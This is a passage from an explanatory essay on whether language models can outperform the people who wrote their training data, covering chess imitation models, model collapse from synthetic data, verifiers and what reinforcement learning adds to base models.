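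| Identical choices | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With five voters, the first two cases look the same. With 101 voters, they are 28 points apart, and adding more players with the same blind spot would never get the vote past 70%. The vote plateaus there, but the remaining error isn't irreducible, because a stronger player could see the trap from the same position.

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the model capped at 1500 in a similar way. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that the moves varied less when the cap was higher.

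This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. Less variety could also mean that more players had found the right move, rather than that they shared a mistake.

None of the models got much beyond 1500, but matches in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) suggest that a network of this size can play better. CHSM8, a larger chess model, outplayed the model capped at 1500 by an estimated 363 rating points. It outplayed a model the same size as the capped one, trained on Lichess games without a rating cap, by only 166.

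### Three routes past the individual author

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting, which averages out individual errors, as one of three ways a model can do better than the people who wrote its training data. The model can also pick the right specialist for each question or combine what different specialists know. To test these, the researchers invented a world with about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts who each knew some of the facts wrote paragraphs about this world. A language model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

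Averaging works if the experts make different errors. In this experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts, the model got over 80% of the answers right at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The most common answer is usually right even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because about 20 of them give the right answer while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

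Picking the right specialist can work even when non-specialists share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each gets 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates it at temperature 1 gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The model gets 70% if they write equally about both subjects, and 58% if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject.

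The model can win at temperature 1 here because the authors no longer contribute equally to every question, as the chess theorem assumed. For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if:

average over questions of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well an author does on a question, and g is the author's share of the text about it. Authors who do better on a question must therefore tend to write more about it.

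In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100%. It was higher when the experts kept more strictly to their own areas, but even in the loosest setting, an expert wrote down only 20% of the facts in an area they knew nothing about. Real authors can write more than that about subjects they don't know well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the people who write the most about some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, seem to be the least accurate.

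The third route is for questions that no single author can answer. One expert may know who wrote a film, and another may know which award that person won, but neither can say which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's area, then tested it on two-step facts that crossed areas. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It got over 60% when it was allowed to name the intermediate person or thing first, but they note that this changes the problem, because each step is then something that one of the experts knows.

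This route requires enough examples of combining facts. Abreu and colleagues assume that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data. If so, a model should learn to chain facts when storing every two-step answer separately takes more room than storing the single facts plus a chaining procedure of fixed size. With 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, the model should have learned to chain unless that procedure was large. It had learned nearly all the single facts, so if it could chain them reliably, it would have scored far above 34%. Real training evidently doesn't favour simple solutions as strongly as Abreu and colleagues assume.

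Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Good moves that few players find

A vote can also discard good ideas. If one player in ten sees a winning sacrifice and four in ten choose the same safe move, a model trained on their games plays the safe move at low temperature. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture of Masters* that models trained on pooled games suppress rare but effective strategies in this way.

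As an alternative, they started with the chess model that had no rating cap and trained ten copies of it, each on a different grandmaster's games. They combined the five best copies with a router, which learns to choose two of the five at each step of the computation. Against Stockfish's lowest level, the original model scored 54%, the copies 58% to 66%, and the combination about 69%.

The combination also beat versions of the same size whose copies had learned from random shares of the grandmasters' games. Those versions had as many copies to choose from, but none specialised in particular players. The gain therefore seems to come from picking the right specialist.

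This model is still far weaker than the grandmasters, whose average rating was 2817. The copies made illegal moves in 13% to 22% of their games, which counted as losses. Preventing illegal moves raised the scores of the five best copies by 11 to 15 points.

Imitating better players doesn't always help, either. CHSM8 learned from about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. A version trained further on stronger players' games reached 1890 on Stockfish's own scale, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. Badanin then trained 14 copies on the games of individual top players, and none became clearly stronger. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games improved the most at predicting its player's moves but lost the most strength, falling to 1850.

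One likely reason is that a game record shows which move a grandmaster chose but not the calculation behind it. Badanin cites another transformer, only slightly larger than CHSM8, that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without looking ahead. It was trained on Stockfish's evaluations of possible moves, so its data included how good each move was, not just which one somebody played. A network of about this size can therefore play much better than CHSM8 if its data contain more of the expert's judgement.

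### Where the ceiling lies

Cunningham distinguishes between a model doing better than the average person, better than the best single person across all questions, and better than the best person on each question. Averaging out errors and picking specialists can achieve the first two. The third is harder, because a vote among moves selects a move that somebody chose, and picking a specialist gives that specialist's answer.

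Cunningham suggests that a model could still do better than the people who produced its data by combining information from different people, as in the two-step questions, or by noticing a pattern that people missed. For example, a model trained on astronomical records might predict Venus's position more accurately than the astronomers who made them. He found no clear example of a language model noticing such a pattern, but it is possible in principle, because data can contain evidence for things that nobody who produced it realised.

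A model could also use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. People can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

A model that imitates many authors can therefore do better than the best of them, but how much better still depends on what they know collectively, including what their records imply. Even after the training data cover every task, more text can improve performance if the new authors make different mistakes or know different things. If they have the same gaps as the old ones, performance can level off well below what is possible.

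Cunningham (2026) argues in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that models trained on human judgement can reach the limits of human expertise but rarely go beyond them. He attributes the growing number of discoveries by language models to training against the real world, where test results determine whether an answer is right. Chess programs had already far surpassed human players by learning from games against themselves, in which the rules determine who wins.

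## Whether a model can usefully produce its own training data

A chess program that learns from its own games never runs out of data, because it can always play another one. If language models could also generate useful training data for themselves, their learning would no longer be limited to the tasks and examples that people write down, but an argument from information theory suggests that they can't.

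### The objection from information theory

Suppose a model M learned about the world, W, from a collection of text, X. M then writes new text, Y, and a second model, M′, learns from Y alone. The objection runs:

1. Everything M knows about W came from X.
2. M writes Y using only what it learned, plus random choices that have nothing to do with W.
3. M′ learns about W only from Y.
4. Therefore M′ has no more information about W than M has.
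5. Therefore M′ can't perform better than M.

Step 4 follows from the first three by the data processing inequality, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss in connection with synthetic data. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Here it gives:

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X)

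For example, suppose M's training text ends the day before an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. The result is one bit of information, and the training text doesn't contain it. M can write a million news reports about the result, but they will be guesses, and a model trained on them will still be no better than chance at naming the winner.

Pure imitation also has no tendency to improve anything. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write Q for the probabilities M gives to different texts and R for those of M′. The loss of M′ on text written by M is then:

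loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the irreducible error, which here is the randomness in M's output. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only if they are identical, so the best possible M′ is an exact copy of M.

The theorem is not in dispute, but the argument also relies on two assumptions that can be false. Step 3 requires that nothing except M's writing influences the training of M′, and step 5 requires that performance depends only on how much information a model has.

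### Model collapse

Real copies are worse than exact ones because a finite sample leaves things out. If one kind of text makes up a thousandth of M's output and M′ trains on a thousand samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contain it. If each model only reproduces what was in its sample, that kind of text never returns, so coverage shrinks from one generation to the next. Overall variety declines much more slowly. Zenil and colleagues measure it as the chance that two random samples differ, which falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average when each generation trains on N samples. With a thousand samples, it takes about 690 generations to halve.

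Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They tested it on a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next generation trained on this generated text. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, an increase of about 0.34 in the loss. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

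Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything that came before. For linear regression, they could calculate the results. If the first model has error e, the error after n generations is:

replacing: n × e

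accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if each generation's data replace the previous data, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however many generations follow. Later generations add less error because generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, which scales the effect of its noise by 1/i and its contribution to the squared error by 1/i².

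The researchers also trained small language models on simple children's stories. The loss rose over the generations when each model's output replaced the earlier stories, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to them. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the first generation learned from synthetic text. Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

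In the regression formula, accumulating data never reduces the error below that of the first model. Keeping the real data therefore addresses the concern that synthetic data will ruin later models, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can improve them.

Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. In an earlier version of the Wikipedia experiment, perplexity settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is a collapse by the first definition but not by the second. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because those predictions usually assume that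 developers delete all the real data. However, they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

Some later results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and stability depends on a sufficiently high share of real data.

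When a model trains partly on its own output, the share of real data may not have to stay above any fixed level. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation blends the previous model with the real distribution. If the real distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the original error left after t generations is 1/(t + 1), which tends to zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The calculation leaves out sampling noise, which stays under control only if the absolute amount of real data per generation keeps growing.

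*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term "collapse" when a model's error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model could collapse in this sense and still be better than its predecessor.

The largest of these experiments, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), tested a single generation of synthetic data. It trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some of the data was web text that another language model had rephrased in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster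 than models trained on ordinary text alone. "Textbooks" newly written by a language model were clearly worse than web text when used alone, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

The model that wrote this text had 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on a large dataset of its own. Some of the benefit to the new models may therefore have come from its existing knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve itself. However, larger models didn't necessarily write better training data, which suggests that the form of the text mattered as well as the knowledge behind it.

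### What computation can add

DeepMind's AlphaZero program, introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, shogi and Go without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, focusing on the sequences of moves that the network rates highly. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.

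The network then trains on these games. It learns to predict which moves the search preferred and which player went on to win from each position. This improves its first guesses, so the next search starts from better ones and produces better games. In a 1,000-game match that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest.

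AlphaZero is a problem for step 5. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, and together with the random choices made in training they determine everything AlphaZero learns. Its millions of games added no information to the rules in the sense of the data processing inequality, but someone who has only read the rules can't play like AlphaZero.

Finzi and colleagues explain this by pointing out that standard information theory assumes unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the rules would be enough, because you could work out the best move in every position. When computation is limited, working out the consequences of information you already have can make you much more capable. Zenil and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number. The number already determines its factors, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computation.

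To measure what a learner with limited computation can get from data, Finzi and colleagues define a quantity they call epiplexity. Consider all programs P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises:

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can find. The other term is the remaining randomness. A row of alternating zeros and ones has little of either, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses have a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity.

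A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is half a million bits. The area is small both for data the model masters immediately and for data on which it never makes progress.

The researchers tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. All three rules in the test were equally short:

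| Rule | What 48 steps produce | What the language model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A shifted copy of the original row | Everything, very quickly |
| 30 | A row that looks random | Nothing |
| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | More and more as computation increased |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite value of its left neighbour, so an even number of steps only moves the pattern sideways. Rule 54 produced far more learnable structure than the other two rules from the same amount of computation. Whether computation produces useful training data therefore depends on the kind of computation.

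Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting better at translation. M also can't compute who won the election. Computation refutes step 5 only where the answer follows from something the model already has, as in chess and mathematics.

### What a verifier can add

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct solution in 20 tries is:

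1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

On 1,000 such problems, the model would make 20,000 attempts. About 2,000 of these would be correct, and the model would solve about 880 of the problems at least once. Training on all 20,000 attempts would teach the next model to be right about 10% of the time. A verifier, such as a proof checker, can pick out the 2,000 correct solutions, and the next model can train on those alone.

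Repeated tries help only on problems that the model solves some of the time. If a model gets 10% of 1,000 problems right because it always solves the same 100 and never solves the other 900, then 20 tries at each problem are no better than one.

The verifier also has to be accurate, especially when correct solutions are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and some of the wrong ones. The table shows what share of the accepted solutions would be correct:

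| | Accepts no wrong solutions | Accepts 1% of wrong solutions | Accepts 10% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds on 10% of attempts | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| Model succeeds on 1% of attempts | 100% | 50% | 9% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore fill the training data with mistakes when the problems get harder.

Step 3 of the objection fails here, because M′ learns from the verifier's verdicts as well as from M's writing. When one attempt in ten is correct, a verdict provides at most 0.47 bits of information on average, so it can take many attempts to learn much. A laboratory test can add facts about the world that nobody knew. A proof checker instead contributes reliable computation, like the search in AlphaZero, because its verdict already follows from the axioms and the proof.

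Experiments confirm that verification can make harmful synthetic data useful. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a transformer was trained on 10 million unverified arithmetic examples generated by another model. It did worse than the generator, even though it had 50 times as many training examples. Performance rose steadily as the selection of examples became more accurate, and with accurate enough selection the new model did better than the generator.

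*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an image generator trained on its own output over many rounds. The generator was first trained on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier network trained on 60,000 real pictures selected the 10% of the generator's pictures that looked most real, and the generator trained on those. The pictures improved quickly and then levelled off. Without the verifier, the pictures deteriorated badly.

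After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of how far its pictures were from real ones. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real pictures did better, scoring 17.6. The verifier had passed on only part of the information in the real pictures. This kind of loop is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than supplying one.

For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated training pulls the model towards whatever the verifier believes. Let θₖ be the model's parameters after k rounds and θᵥ the values at the centre of the verifier's beliefs. With enough synthetic data in each round, the expected squared distance between them is at most:

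ρ²ᵏ × the initial squared distance

where ρ is a number below 1. If ρ is 0.9, less than 2% of the initial squared distance remains after 20 rounds. When the verifier is right, the model converges on the truth. When the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first but then levels off or gets worse, and a model that started out closer to the truth than its verifier ends up further away.

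The same pattern appears in language models. Yi and colleagues had a small language model write news summaries, and in each round kept the 12.5% that best matched summaries written by people. The model's scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. *Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models on mathematical reasoning that a reward model had filtered. With the same amount of synthetic data in every round, performance rose at first and then fell. When the amount increased each round, performance mostly kept rising, although it could still decline after very extensive training.

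Zenil and colleagues ran a small test in which a program had to infer the hidden rule behind a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight digits and added one in each of 14 rounds. Its accuracy on later digits stayed at 54% when it added its own predictions, but rose to 99% when it received the true digits instead. In both cases, its current rule fit every digit it had accepted, so this fit didn't show whether it was improving. However, the test's "verifier" supplied the correct digits instead of checking the program's predictions, so the result mostly shows the value of real data.

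### Where verifiers exist

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the data processing inequality to derive a ceiling for each task. Let X now be the prompt and Y the desired answer. The reliability ceiling is:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt. Suppose four answers are equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty, and the prompt rules out two of them. One of the two bits remains, so R* is 0.5. By this measure, no model can be more reliable than that, whatever its size or training data.

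Majumdar puts the ceiling at 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, because the prompt determines which answers are correct. The ceiling is lower for factual questions with missing context, but a user can raise it by adding the missing facts. Majumdar argues that it stays below 1 for creative writing, however much context the user adds, because the quality of an answer is partly subjective.

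This ceiling is a kind of irreducible error. It depends on what is in the prompt, not on who produced the training data, so it gives no reason to doubt that synthetic data can help a model reach it. For creative writing, the ceiling is also an odd measure of quality. When R* is low, a model can't predict which poem the user had in mind, but it might still write a better one. Majumdar reports that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. That fits the theory, but it could also reflect how those benchmarks award points.

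In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that self-play was spectacularly successful in Go, which they called a completely self-contained environment. They thought similar methods might be valuable for generating code, but expected domains that improve greatly through self-play to be "the exception rather than the rule". They didn't expect indefinite self-improvement on open-ended tasks such as translation.

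Formal mathematics is the closest thing to a game because a proof checker can reject a wrong proof, however convincing it looks, and a model can invent its own theorems to practise on. The proofs of 2026 show how far models have come in mathematics, but not how much of that ability came from data the models produced themselves. A mathematical model also needs a supply of problems at the right level, whereas a chess program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, it has only a 0.2% chance of finding a proof in 20 tries. A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

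Code is a weaker case. A computer can run a program, test its output and measure its speed, so a model can learn from millions of its own attempts. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. Such programs are the wrongly accepted solutions in the table above, and they do more damage as the problems get harder. If the specification is vague, tests also can't show whether a program does what the customer wanted. Self-produced data should therefore help most with precisely specified parts of programming, such as making a sorting routine faster, and least with deciding what to build.

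A model can try to judge its own work when there is no outside check, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites research on planning problems in which self-criticism sometimes made the plans worse, and the gains came from a sound external verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its solutions made it better at solving problems, though training it to solve problems didn't automatically make it better at checking. Training a checker reliably still requires someone to know which of its verdicts are right.

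*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) lets the verifier change along with the system it judges, and warns that such a verifier can reinforce its own errors. This might happen in translation, for example. A model could translate a sentence into French and back, and keep the translation if the sentence comes back unchanged. That would catch some errors, but if the model misunderstood an idiom the same way in both directions, the mistake would pass the test and enter the training data.

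People can judge translations too, and a model can learn from their judgements. The theorem of Yi and colleagues suggests that the gains would then level off near what the judges know, and Cunningham expects the same for models trained on human judgement. So Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that models won't improve in most domains the way they did in Go. But their exceptions include much of mathematics and programming, where a model can keep producing useful examples long after people have stopped writing new ones.

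## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones

If reinforcement learning only makes language models more reliable at what they can already do, a plateau in pretraining would eventually limit the finished models too.

### Training on checkable problems

To train a model with this kind of reinforcement learning, developers need a pretrained model, a large set of problems and a program that checks answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual cycle in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning. The checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or, for a coding problem, if the model's code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more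 likely and the failures less likely, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

One common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in correct attempts and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. The model never gets a worked solution to imitate. Flawed reasoning earns the full reward if the final answer is correct.

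When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore gets no signal from the problems for which it most needs new ways of reasoning.

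### Counting what a model can already do

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers often compare pass@k before and after. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 60%, it may only have made an existing ability more reliable, though most users would say the model has learned to solve the problem.

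A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so one model can score higher than another at one k and lower at a different k. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a second always solves the same 28% of problems and never solves the rest. With a single attempt per problem, the second scores higher, 28% to 10%. With 256 attempts, the first solves practically every problem and the second still solves 28%.

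Whether an ability "already exists" by this measure depends on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would write any proof by luck. Guessing can also inflate the number of problems solved. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

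### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems that include pictures, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training.

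In one of their own training runs, a 7-billion-parameter model practised on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, practice problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the new ones. By then the model was probably learning the specific practice problems, so part of the drop in pass@k at large k may come from training too long on too few problems.

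The sets of solved problems also overlapped. In the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its base model 23, and the base model had missed only one of those 20. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the hardest school problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt used sound reasoning in 24 of 25 cases.

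*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each and was right on 23.5% of single attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning stays within the bounds of the base model. They suspect that there are so many possible texts that a model finds rewarded ones only near those pretraining already made likely. A model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, however, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. On this view, a new ability has to come from data that contain it, much as the coverage argument assumes. The trained models could still improve a lot within the base model's bounds, because their pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

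A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), attributes the fall in pass@k mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If none of the sampled attempts uses the right approach, training can settle on a wrong one, making the right one even rarer.

A falling total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with a base pass@256 of zero became solvable after training, while others that had been solvable no longer were. Some of these changes must be chance. A problem that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of no success in 256 attempts and a 23% chance of at least one in the next 256, even if the model learns nothing in between. More convincingly, in a second experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight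 attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

### Learning to combine skills

Other researchers found larger gains with longer or differently designed training. The ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, with extra measures to keep the training stable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. But it is hard to prove that a strategy is new to a model whose pretraining text is unknown.

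Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function might remove repeated letters and another reverse the string, so applying both to "balloon" gives "balon" and then "nolab". They first taught a language model with 8 billion parameters each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two functions, with a reward based only on whether the answer was right. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

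Practice on pairs also helped with longer chains. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three functions in a row and from 1% to 15% on four. Practice on single functions left accuracy near zero on anything longer than two. With five functions, the lead over the first-stage model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. On problems with one or two functions, where the first-stage model already did well with many attempts, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

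Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct attempts. Trained on the same two-function problems, rejection fine-tuning reached 15% on held-out pairs, against 64% for reinforcement learning, and never got above 2.6% on three functions. Since the training problems were identical, they can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely and uses fresh attempts at every step, and either of these might explain its advantage.

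The new skill carried over to another task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for instance, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). In a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, reinforcement learning on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%. A model without those basics failed completely.

In this experiment, reinforcement learning might have restored a general tendency to combine functions that the first stage had suppressed, rather than taught a new skill. The first stage trained the model on single functions only, and more than half of the resulting model's errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether. The original language model had presumably seen many nested functions in ordinary code. Even if reinforcement learning only restored this tendency, it would still have made the model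 able to apply it to functions that no pretraining text described.

Other experiments also found that practice on separate skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also helps with the separate skills, but practice on separate skills doesn't reliably help with combined tasks.

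Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. This model practised only on problems with three or more parts, whereas the string model practised on pairs, so the conflicting results may be partly due to a shortage of successful attempts. The starting point also mattered in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. A short course of supervised examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning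 then raised it to about 50%.

Ma and Anand are more pessimistic in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They had models write programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids, and found that reinforcement learning maintained, but didn't increase, the depth to which the models had learned to combine operations in supervised training.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite result. Its model was pretrained on an artificial language, using only elementary steps such as replacing one symbol with a string of others. All the rules of such a language are known, so a program can classify every step as elementary, a valid shortcut or an error, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that its pretrained version rarely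 solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off.

The two camps may partly be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) observes that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is about 0.02%. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it solves the 30-step problem on 21% of attempts. Judged by pass@1024, the model has gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

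### What pretraining contained

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested both camps' claims on models trained entirely on data they had generated. The models had 100 million parameters and were first trained on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning, each on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They measured pass@128 and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

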